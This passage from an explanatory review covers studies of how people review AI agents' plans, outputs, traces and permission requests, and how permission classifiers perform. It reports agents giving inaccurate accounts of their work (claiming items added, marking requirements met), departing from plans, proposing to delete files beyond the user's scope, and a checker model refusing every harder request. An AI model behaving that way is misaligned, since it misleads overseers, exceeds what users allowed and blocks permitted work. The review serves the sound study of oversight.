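- **Level:** whether the person makes a single small change, such as deleting an arrow, or a larger one, such as merging several boxes or splitting one.

In the museum example, a user could delete the reseller step by hand, select the two payment steps and ask the planner to compare prices first, or ask it to rewrite the whole plan for Saturday.

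Thirteen people from one industrial research lab each used two versions of the system. The basic version allowed small direct edits and written requests about the whole plan. The advanced version added tools for merging and splitting, and also allowed requests about selected boxes. With each version, participants repaired plans for four questions, such as finding the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players, and then ran the repaired plans to get answers.

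| | Basic version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan completeness (0 to 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.16 | 8.26 |
| Mental effort of direct edits (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 3.92 |
| Editing operations per task | 29.8 | 45.4 |

The difference in correct answers, 37 out of 52 against 33 out of 52, could easily be chance. The advanced tools made direct editing feel easier, but there is no sign that they produced better plans. Nearly all participants used language models heavily, so ordinary users might have had more trouble with either version.

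He, Kim and colleagues also report that trust grew during the session, from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, but the two ratings came from different questions. Participants were first asked whether information from language models is accurate, and later whether the merging and splitting tools made appropriate changes. Measuring a change in trust requires asking the same question both times. The researchers also observed during the sessions that participants checked less carefully later on.

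### When the person is right and the revision is wrong

A reviewer who finds a flaw and describes the exact repair may still not get a better plan, because a language model has to make the revision. He, Kim and colleagues tested that step without human participants. They made 1,150 faulty plans by altering 200 correct ones in known ways, such as removing a box or assigning a subtask to the wrong agent. They then gave the planner an accurate instruction for correcting each one.

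On mathematics problems, where the revised plans could be run and their answers checked, accuracy depended heavily on how much of the plan the planner saw and rewrote. On average, 84% of answers were correct when it rewrote the whole plan, 55% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part, and 66% when it saw the whole plan but could change only the selected part.

The results also depended on the kind of repair. The narrow method did slightly better than a full rewrite when the repair changed the wording of one subtask (90% correct against 86%), but much worse when the repair added a missing subtask (13% against 86%).

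A full rewrite sometimes changed parts of the plan that nobody had asked it to change. One participant in the user study compared it to "rolling a dice". After a rewrite, the reviewer has to reread the whole plan or risk accepting a new error along with the fix.

Real faults were harder to repair than planted ones. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play the user and request repairs to the 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. Requests about the whole plan led to correct answers for 20 plans, while requests about a selected part did so for only 1. Many of these plans had several interrelated defects, whereas each plan with a planted fault had a single known defect. A test that plants one error per plan may therefore overstate how often review ends in a working plan.

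Testers should keep both the reviewer's instruction and the revised plan, so they can tell whether a mistake came from the reviewer or the agent. If the reviewer writes "add the child's ticket" and the revised plan still has only two tickets, the reviewer understood the plan but the agent didn't correct it, so training the reviewer wouldn't help.

### Preferring a plan without understanding it

Other studies have found that people like planning tools, but that isn't evidence that they review plans well. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets with and without a planning mode, in which the agent asked clarifying questions and then proposed at most seven one-sentence steps. People preferred the planning mode and made fewer refinements with it, but the finished spreadsheets didn't differ notably.

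The tasks had no single right answer, so the experiment doesn't measure whether people caught mistakes. Kumar and colleagues attribute the benefits mainly to features such as the clarifying questions. These questions help draw out preferences, but someone can answer them well without reading the plan closely.

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) replaces the usual block of text with a structured plan that shows the agent's assumptions and lets developers comment on each part. A study with 16 developers compared it with the planning modes of two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Developers using Waypoint directed more of their changes at what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer at how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control, but took longer. The shift in what they changed is some evidence that they understood the plans, though it doesn't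 show how many flaws they would have missed.

Before building the tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, mostly professional software developers. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Relying on later checks can be sensible when code is easy to inspect and undo, but it is a poor way to oversee an agent that makes payments.

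### Treating the plan as a record of what happened

Some developers judge an agent's finished work by its plan instead of checking the work itself. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents, nearly all of them several times a week. They found, citing five participants, that developers treated the plan as a faithful proxy for what the agent had done. One said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between." These developers assumed the code was good if the plan looked good.

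Reviewing a plan instead of the code is attractive because the plan is much shorter. The developers had also often put considerable effort into drafting it with the agent. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, so they don't simply accept whatever the agent first proposes. But careful work on a plan helps only if the agent then follows it.

Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which programming agents frequently departed from the plans they were told to follow. In early trials of the spreadsheet tool, a single agent instructed to both plan and execute sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning, or the plan when it was supposed to be executing it. Kumar and colleagues solved this by using two agents with different tools, so that the planning agent could not edit the spreadsheet.

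The interviews can't show how common the habit is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, where a departure from the plan does less harm. The habit also isn't necessarily a mistake. Reading only the plan is an efficient way to review an agent that follows its plans in 99% of runs, but if the agent follows them in only 80%, the reviewer can't see what went wrong in the rest. Dhanorkar and colleagues don't measure how often agents follow their plans, but a tester can do so without human participants by comparing accepted plans with the logs of what the agent did.

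### A comprehension test for plans

A more direct way to measure understanding is to ask people what the agent will do. Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions already use forward simulation, in which people predict a system's output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants practised on 20 cases, then used the explanation they saw to predict the AI's decision in 20 more. The task required no outside knowledge, so people who scored above the 50% expected from guessing must have learned something about the AI's rule.

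*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) includes a test closer to the work of an agent. After seeing three examples of a scripted character's behaviour, people watched it move around a grid in a new example and predicted its next five steps. The researchers stopped at five so that people wouldn't tire. Neither experiment gave people a written plan to approve, so the questions need some adapting.

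The credit card task from *Plan-Then-Execute* shows how this could work. The user asks the agent to check the debt on a card ending in 12345, pay $12,000 towards it from a particular savings card, and report what will be due in the next 30 days. The plan's three top-level steps are to inquire about the debt, deduct funds to repay it, and check future bills. Participants approve, edit or reject the plan as they normally would. They answer the questions afterwards, with the plan still on screen, because seeing the questions first would make them read more carefully than usual.

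Testers can ask people to **predict the agent's next action**. For example, if the agent finds that the debt is $11,400, will it pay $12,000, pay $11,400, ask the user, or stop? The plan never mentions an amount, so the tester has to find the answer by running the agent, perhaps 20 times. If it pays $12,000 in 19 of those runs, that is the correct answer. If its actions vary too much between runs, nobody could know the answer, and the developer should make the plan specify what the agent will do.

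The answers can't come from the plan alone, even where it seems clear. This plan includes obtaining a password and a verification code and logging in to the bank, but the actions that He and colleagues list for the automatic run are a balance check, a payment and a check of upcoming bills, with no login. A participant who took the plan literally would wrongly predict a login, through no fault of their own.

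Some people will also guess correctly from common sense. To allow for this, another group should answer the same questions after seeing only the user's request. If 70% of people predict the payment correctly with the plan and 60% without it, the plan has added only 10 percentage points. The most informative questions cover cases where the agent does something a sensible person wouldn't expect.

**Predicting side effects.** The tester asks what will have changed when the agent finishes, such as whether there will be less money in savings or whether the agent will have paid the bills due in the next 30 days. The agent will only have looked up the bills, but someone who skims a step headed "Check the credit card's future outstanding bills" could easily think it had paid them. For the TV repair, the tester would ask how many appointments the user will have. The answer is two, which most of the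 participants seem to have missed.

**Finding the assumptions.** The plan works only if the five digits identify a single card, the savings account holds at least $12,000, and the bank records the payment before the agent checks the upcoming bills. Asking people to list such assumptions partly tests their patience. It is probably better to change one fact and ask whether the plan would still work, for example if the user had two cards ending in 12345. Some changes should make no difference, such as the savings card being with another bank if the agent can handle that, so that people can't score well by objecting to everything.

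Some assumptions can't be found in the plan. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Testers should report these cases separately, as they would errors that aren't visible on the screen.

The original planted flaw is unsuitable for testing whether people can repair a plan, because the agent usually succeeded despite it. A better flaw would be paying from the user's current account instead of the savings card named in the request. The evidence is on screen, and the result is wrong every time the agent follows the plan. Half of the participants see the flawed plan and half see a sound one. The tester then runs every edited plan to check that the agent pays exactly $12,000 once, from the right account to the right card, and still reports the upcoming bills.

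An average plan score would hide both the share of flawed plans that people repaired and the share of sound plans that they broke. For example, an editing tool might raise the share repaired from 40% to 60% but also raise the share broken from 2% to 8%. If leaving a flawed plan unrepaired is as harmful as breaking a sound one, this tool does more good than harm only when more than about 23% of the agent's plans are flawed.

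No one has yet shown that people who answer such questions well also catch more errors in agents' plans. Testers can check this by comparing each participant's predictions with their repairs. If people who predict better also make better repairs, the questions could be an easy way to compare different wordings of a plan. People who predict the payment correctly but fail to redirect it may need better editing tools. Those who can't predict it need a plan that states the action in full, such as "Pay $12,000 from the savings card ending in 0011 to the credit card ending in 12345", instead of the current "Transfer from savings card to credit card".

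## Whether people notice errors that look right

An agent can make a mistake while carrying out a sound plan. The reviewer then has to find it in the finished work, perhaps with help from the trace. This is fairly easy if a test fails or an error message appears. But a silent error gives no warning, and the work passes the checks the reviewer can see, so it looks finished and correct.

### An experiment with silent defects

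The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues compared how people handled correct code, silent defects and visible failures. Thirty-six people, mostly with intermediate Python skills, each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up members' bills. For each person, the agent got two functions right, put a silent defect in two and failed visibly on two.

Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They also had to run a set of checks whose contents they couldn't see, and could move on only once the code passed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Code with a silent defect passed at once. A visible failure was hard to overlook, because the code failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem.

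Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and intermediate programmers 39%, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57%.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing the code probably accounts for part of that gap, so it doesn't show that people would catch more errors if an interface slowed them down.

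People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale for the task where they fixed the defect. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones, so testers probably don't need the smart glasses.

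### Why checking did not find the defect

In the billing task, the function had to add a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's defective version also ignored refunds. If a member pays $50 for a class and gets a $50 refund, the balance should be zero, but the defective version returns $50.

A participant who tried that one example would have seen the defect immediately. Rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to check its own code wouldn't necessarily have revealed it. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge wouldn't have revealed it, because the code handled cancellations correctly.

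Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in all 71 cases:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the provided checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
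| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the study required, so most weren't just clicking through. But 29 of the 43 misses happened because people never tested anything specific to the task. One participant said of the test cases and the provided checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

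Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, with 9 of 12 participants fixing the defect. In the hardest, the function had to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but the defective version also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 10 to 11 and another from 11 to 12 became a single two-hour class. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed this, perhaps because a refund is a more obvious thing to try than a shared boundary. Average confidence was still above 4 out of 5.

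People fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51.4% in the last three. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the later tasks, but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better. When they had produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

Some of the rise may come from practice and some from the scores participants saw between rounds, so the first-round figure is the better guide to everyday review.

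### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This could mean that a failure makes people more alert but a single success relaxes them again.

The samples are too small to rely on. The 24 cases came from twelve people and the 11 cases from six. Even if every case were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, at about 29% to 71% and 0% to 41%. Dissanayake and colleagues found a significant difference when they treated each person as one unit (p = 0.046), and also when they adjusted for task difficulty. But if people had caught one more error among the 11 cases, the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level in a standard test on the individual cases.

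Another reason for doubt is that participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure made people more alert and this simply wore off, the catch rate should have returned to roughly that level, but it fell to 9%. The correct task may have made people complacent, or the drop may be mostly chance. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Testers could settle this by recruiting many more people and randomly varying the number of correct tasks between the failure and the silent error.

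### What people miss in an agent's trace

Programmers can check code by running it, but someone who asks an agent to look up prices has to check its answer against websites or the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the answers of Magentic-UI, the browsing agent from the museum example. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of using agents.

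In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the standard trace. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site in 5 of 10, and comparing annual passes with daily tickets for the Seattle Aquarium in 10 of 12.

The agent's most common mistake in the aquarium task, made six times, was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

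People found the trace long and repetitive, and some didn't follow up on their doubts. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the trace contributed to these failures.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter summaries of completed tasks by hand:

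- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short written justification of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and could always open the full trace as well. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

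| Design | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average seconds on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 427 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 294 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 542 |

The specification did best but took the longest. A gap of six caught errors could easily be due to chance. Each design also came with different questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder, so the study was more useful for generating ideas than for choosing the best design.

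### A faster interface that did not catch more errors

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

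| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds to judge, when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which puts seconds and confidence ratings on the same scale. For two separate groups of answers, the formula is:

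g = [1 − 3 / (4·df − 1)] × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and df is the total number of answers minus two. The part in square brackets corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. For confidence in missed errors, the averages differ by 1.18 points and s is about 1.35, so the difference is 0.88 standard deviations. With 22 missed errors, the correction is 0.96 and g is about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For overall accuracy, the researchers used a variant for paired data, because every participant used both interfaces.

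People who found an error did so about 40 seconds faster, but people who missed one were considerably more confident in the wrong answer. All three estimates are uncertain. Only the interval for the difference in confidence excludes zero, and only barely. That interval was also calculated as if the 22 missed errors were independent, though they came from at most 12 people.

The published figures also show that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the standard trace.

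The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a tick even when that account wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A participant who checked the ticks against the highlighted passages was largely comparing the agent's account with itself. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use. This may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

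### Why a reasonable process is convincing

People in both sets of studies seem to have treated a reasonable-looking process as proof of a correct result. In the second trace study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps were logical or that they would have done the same. In the programming study, passing the checks had a similar effect.

People have reason to give the process some weight, because an agent that searches the wrong website will probably get the wrong answer. But many errors don't make the process look wrong. An agent that estimates the youth price still visits the aquarium's website, looks up tickets, multiplies by four visits and compares the total with an annual pass.

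Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent gets 20 tasks in 100 wrong, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of the tasks it gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. Of the 92 processes that look reasonable to a reviewer, 16 led to a wrong answer, so looking at the process has reduced the chance of an error only from 20% to 17%. If the reviewer instead uses a test that 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones pass, the chance of an error after a pass is under 3%. This is why a reviewer should ask how often a wrong answer would have passed the same check.

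Neither set of studies tests this explanation directly. The explanation rests mostly on what participants said about their decisions, and people don't always know what persuaded them. A direct test would show everyone the same wrong answer, with a tidy process for half of them and a muddled one for the rest. If more people accepted the answer when the process was tidy, the difference in process would be the cause. Testers should also run this comparison with correct answers.

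### Explanations and stated assumptions

Having the agent explain its work often doesn't help people spot mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are short lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. They spent an average of 97 seconds on the incorrect assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they rejected.

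Some assertions came with a plain-English explanation, but even accurate explanations didn't significantly improve people's judgements. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with none. An agent's summary of its own work will often have this flaw, since summaries leave things out.

Whether an explanation helps people notice errors seems to depend on what it contains. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation reduced reliance on incorrect answers. A link to the aquarium's price page makes the answer easier to check, while a fluent paragraph about ticket prices mainly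 makes it sound more complete.

General warnings have a different weakness, which is that reviewers may catch more errors only by rejecting more of everything. The same review covers an experiment with 400 people that tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-trust in at least some cases, but generally didn't make people better at relying on the AI when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong.

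Stating the agent's assumptions is more promising, because it can reveal a choice that nobody would otherwise notice. "Assumed that you do not live in Washington State" takes a second to read, and a user who lives there would know at once that it was wrong. Participants in the trace studies praised the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But the researchers wrote those lists by hand. A real agent would have to recognise its own assumptions, and the ones it misses may well be the ones that cause silent errors. Testers should therefore use the lists that the agent actually produces, and include errors that the lists don't mention.

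### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people must think before they can accept an AI's answer. In the simplest version, people make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Other versions show the answer first but require people to respond to a question about it.

An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on single recommendations. Cognitive forcing reduced over-trust more than ordinary explanations did, though people found the most effective versions frustrating. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AI plans, with 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

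All four groups first saw the plan and the draft. One group then had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and the fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that either prompt is better than none. Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly reduce over-trust either.

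The paper's main results and appendix also contradict each other. In the main results, the assumptions group has the highest accuracy of the four. In the appendix, a model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks gives it the lowest, 33% compared with 52% for the group without a prompt. The appendix's labels may be reversed, because in the same model people also do better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the main results. Until this is resolved, the study is weak support for adding such prompts to an agent.

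Some studies found that forcing could worsen automation bias, according to *Who Does What?* (2026), which classifies the roles people give to language models when making decisions. This may be because people who have answered a question about the plan feel they have checked it.

Asking for a judgement first probably works best for things the user already knows. For example, before the payment screen appears, an interface could ask which day the user wants tickets for and compare the reply with the order. A user who types "Saturday" doesn't have to notice the word "Sunday" in a crowded summary. But this wouldn't help with the aquarium comparison, because someone who had to work out the answer first would have no use for the agent. None of the experiments here tested this kind of question on an agent that makes payments.

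### Evidence from outside the agent's account

Results are most encouraging when reviewers get evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's description of its work. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 software engineering students judged whether an update to an agent had preserved its earlier behaviour. They saw the changed lines either alone, with three raw records of the agent's runs, or with automatically generated tests and their results.

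The median review took 95 seconds with the changed lines alone, 83 with the raw records and 61 with the tests. The tests also reduced both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, so people weren't just becoming more suspicious. The gap between their confidence and their performance shrank from 19 percentage points to 8.

This result probably differs from the programming study's, where passing checks gave people false confidence, because the tests covered different things. A test that compares a charge with an equal refund is good evidence about refunds, but a green tick for "basic functionality" is no evidence about them. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should show which requirements the checks don't test, though they haven't tried this.

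Another approach is to give the reviewer a second agent that investigates the first one's work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific research that saves the code, data and reasoning at every step. A separate audit agent can then trace a claim to its source or rerun an analysis. When the researchers planted errors in the work, people reported nine times as large a share of them with the audit agent as with only the paper and code.

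That effect is far larger than any produced by changing the trace. But the audit agent was also very good at finding planted errors on its own, so people may mainly have been passing on what it told them. The research projects also had far too much code for anyone to read, so people working alone had little chance of finding the errors. The advantage may be smaller for something as short as a booking.

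An auditor is less useful if it shares the first agent's blind spots or lacks the evidence it needs. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of studies of people working with AI, used a Claude model to audit decisions made by GPT models. In the full-paper assessments, the auditor agreed with 83% of the decisions, and the disagreements arose because it couldn't open the full text. A reviewer who saw only that the auditor disagreed might have thought the first agent had made a mistake.

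It is still unclear how much an agent's own records help people review its code. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment in which reviewers see the changed code alone, the raw record of the agent's work, or evidence extracted from that record. The experiment's main measure would be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes.

A test of any such aid needs some errors that the aid misses. Suppose people catch 40% of silent errors alone, and an auditor catches 30%. If people report everything the auditor finds and check the rest as carefully as before, they catch 58%. If they stop checking what the auditor passes, they catch only 30%, which is worse than having no auditor. With an auditor that catches 90%, they catch 94% if they keep checking and 90% if they stop, so their checking matters much less. A weak auditor can therefore do harm even if every error it reports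 is real. Testers can detect this harm only by measuring the catch rate separately for errors the auditor reports and errors it passes.

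## Whether approval still works after many requests

A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, and nearly all of its requests are harmless. As the requests pile up, people check them less carefully, which is called approval fatigue. A test with only five requests can't show how carefully people will check the hundredth, which may delete a database.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

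In the main experiment on this question, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with its agent, Claude Code, in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

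Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and people alone blocked 6. The rest of the table follows from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. People caught only 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the two had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116.

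People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because people missed about 83% of the commands even early on. If everyone had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143.

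Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 requests may have been people who approve everything quickly, and they might have missed it early on as well.

### How far to trust the result

The testers were not working on their own projects and had none of their files at risk. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, and they might be more careful at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

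The published results also don't include the same testers' false rejection rate. If they rejected 3% of harmless requests, similar to the overall rejection rate among real Claude Code users, their d′ was about 0.8, so they had some ability to recognise danger. If they rejected 14%, their d′ was zero, so they couldn't tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

The results don't give the classifier's rate either, but it is probably low. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff. But the two figures come from tests on different actions.

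Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The company also chose the commands, and doesn't list them or say how many different ones it used. A classifier designed to block destructive commands should do well on clearly destructive ones.

Even so, it would take a very large bias to produce a gap of 75 percentage points, so the classifier probably did catch far more of these commands than the testers. It is much less certain that developers would catch only 14% of dangerous commands in their own work.

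### What happens in real sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one request in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of requests.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is hard to compare with this. People often reject a plan because they want something different, but few people have preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder.

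Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission requests.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage as serious as deleting rows from a live production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

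This doesn't show that auto mode caused less harm, because users chose their own mode and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. Some of the harmful commands in manual sessions may also have run under a broad rule, without anyone seeing a request.

Another problem is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they can differ even when both modes do the same amount of harm. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful, and the safety system might flag all 10. If it also flagged 149 harmless sessions in manual mode and 407 in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 10 out of 159 (6.3%) in manual mode and 10 out of 417 (2.4%) in auto mode, which are the published percentages.

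The safety system might well flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because they run longer or because an attempt the classifier blocks still looks alarming. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions, whether or not they were flagged.

### An independent test of the classifier

The classifier did much worse in a test by outside researchers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine work on software systems, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. The user's goal is always clear, but the request leaves open exactly what the agent may act on, how far the effects may reach or how much risk is acceptable. The researchers compared 253 of the agent's actions with an answer key.

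Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the key allowed. This is partly because it allows edits to files inside the project without running the classifier, and these edits made up 36.8% of all actions. But even among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it blocked forbidden actions no more often than permitted ones (29.7% versus 31.9%), which gives a d′ of about zero.

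Ji and colleagues compare their result with Anthropic's earlier estimate that the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. They attribute the difference to a different workload and don't see a contradiction. Anthropic's estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

A later study shows that the AmPermBench tasks are so hard because requests can omit limits that the answer key enforces. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request never mentions this. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's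 files, and the automatic checker approved it.

Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke only rules that were in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, Claude Code's classifier missed 2 of 24 forbidden actions instead of 16, and it blocked 2% of permitted actions instead of 42%.

Stating the rule also changed what the agents did. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules included, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, the rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while real users will forget some of their own limits.

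With a stronger model as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of the 24 actions to 1. This may not reflect better judgment, because the stronger model refused to answer all 197 requests that called for closer reasoning, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The commands in Anthropic's experiment were dangerous whatever the user wanted, while most of the forbidden actions in AmPermBench were wrong only because of a limit the user hadn't stated. A person who knows which files are theirs has information the classifier lacks. Human review might therefore help much more on such tasks than it did in Anthropic's experiment, if the approval request shows whose files the agent is about to delete. Neither AmPermBench study tested this with people.

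### How Claude Code asks now

Claude Code users now see far fewer requests than the testers did. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Approving a plan can also reduce later requests, because one of the approval options starts auto mode.

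Claude Code still asks users for approval when they have written a rule that requires it, or when the agent first tries to read files outside its working folders. It also goes back to asking after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

The testers' catch rate of 13.6% therefore doesn't apply to the current product. A request that follows several blocks may stand out more than one in a long series of requests. But if most of the blocks turn out to be mistakes, as could happen with vague instructions like those in AmPermBench, users may learn to overrule the classifier without much thought. To find out whether they do, testers should plant dangerous actions among these requests, alongside harmless actions that the classifier wrongly blocked.

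Actions the classifier allows now usually run without anyone seeing a request, so the user usually can't catch what the classifier misses. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and writes in its engineering account that auto mode can't replace careful human review there. A company that follows this advice still needs to know how carefully its staff review such changes.

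### Why people stop reading requests

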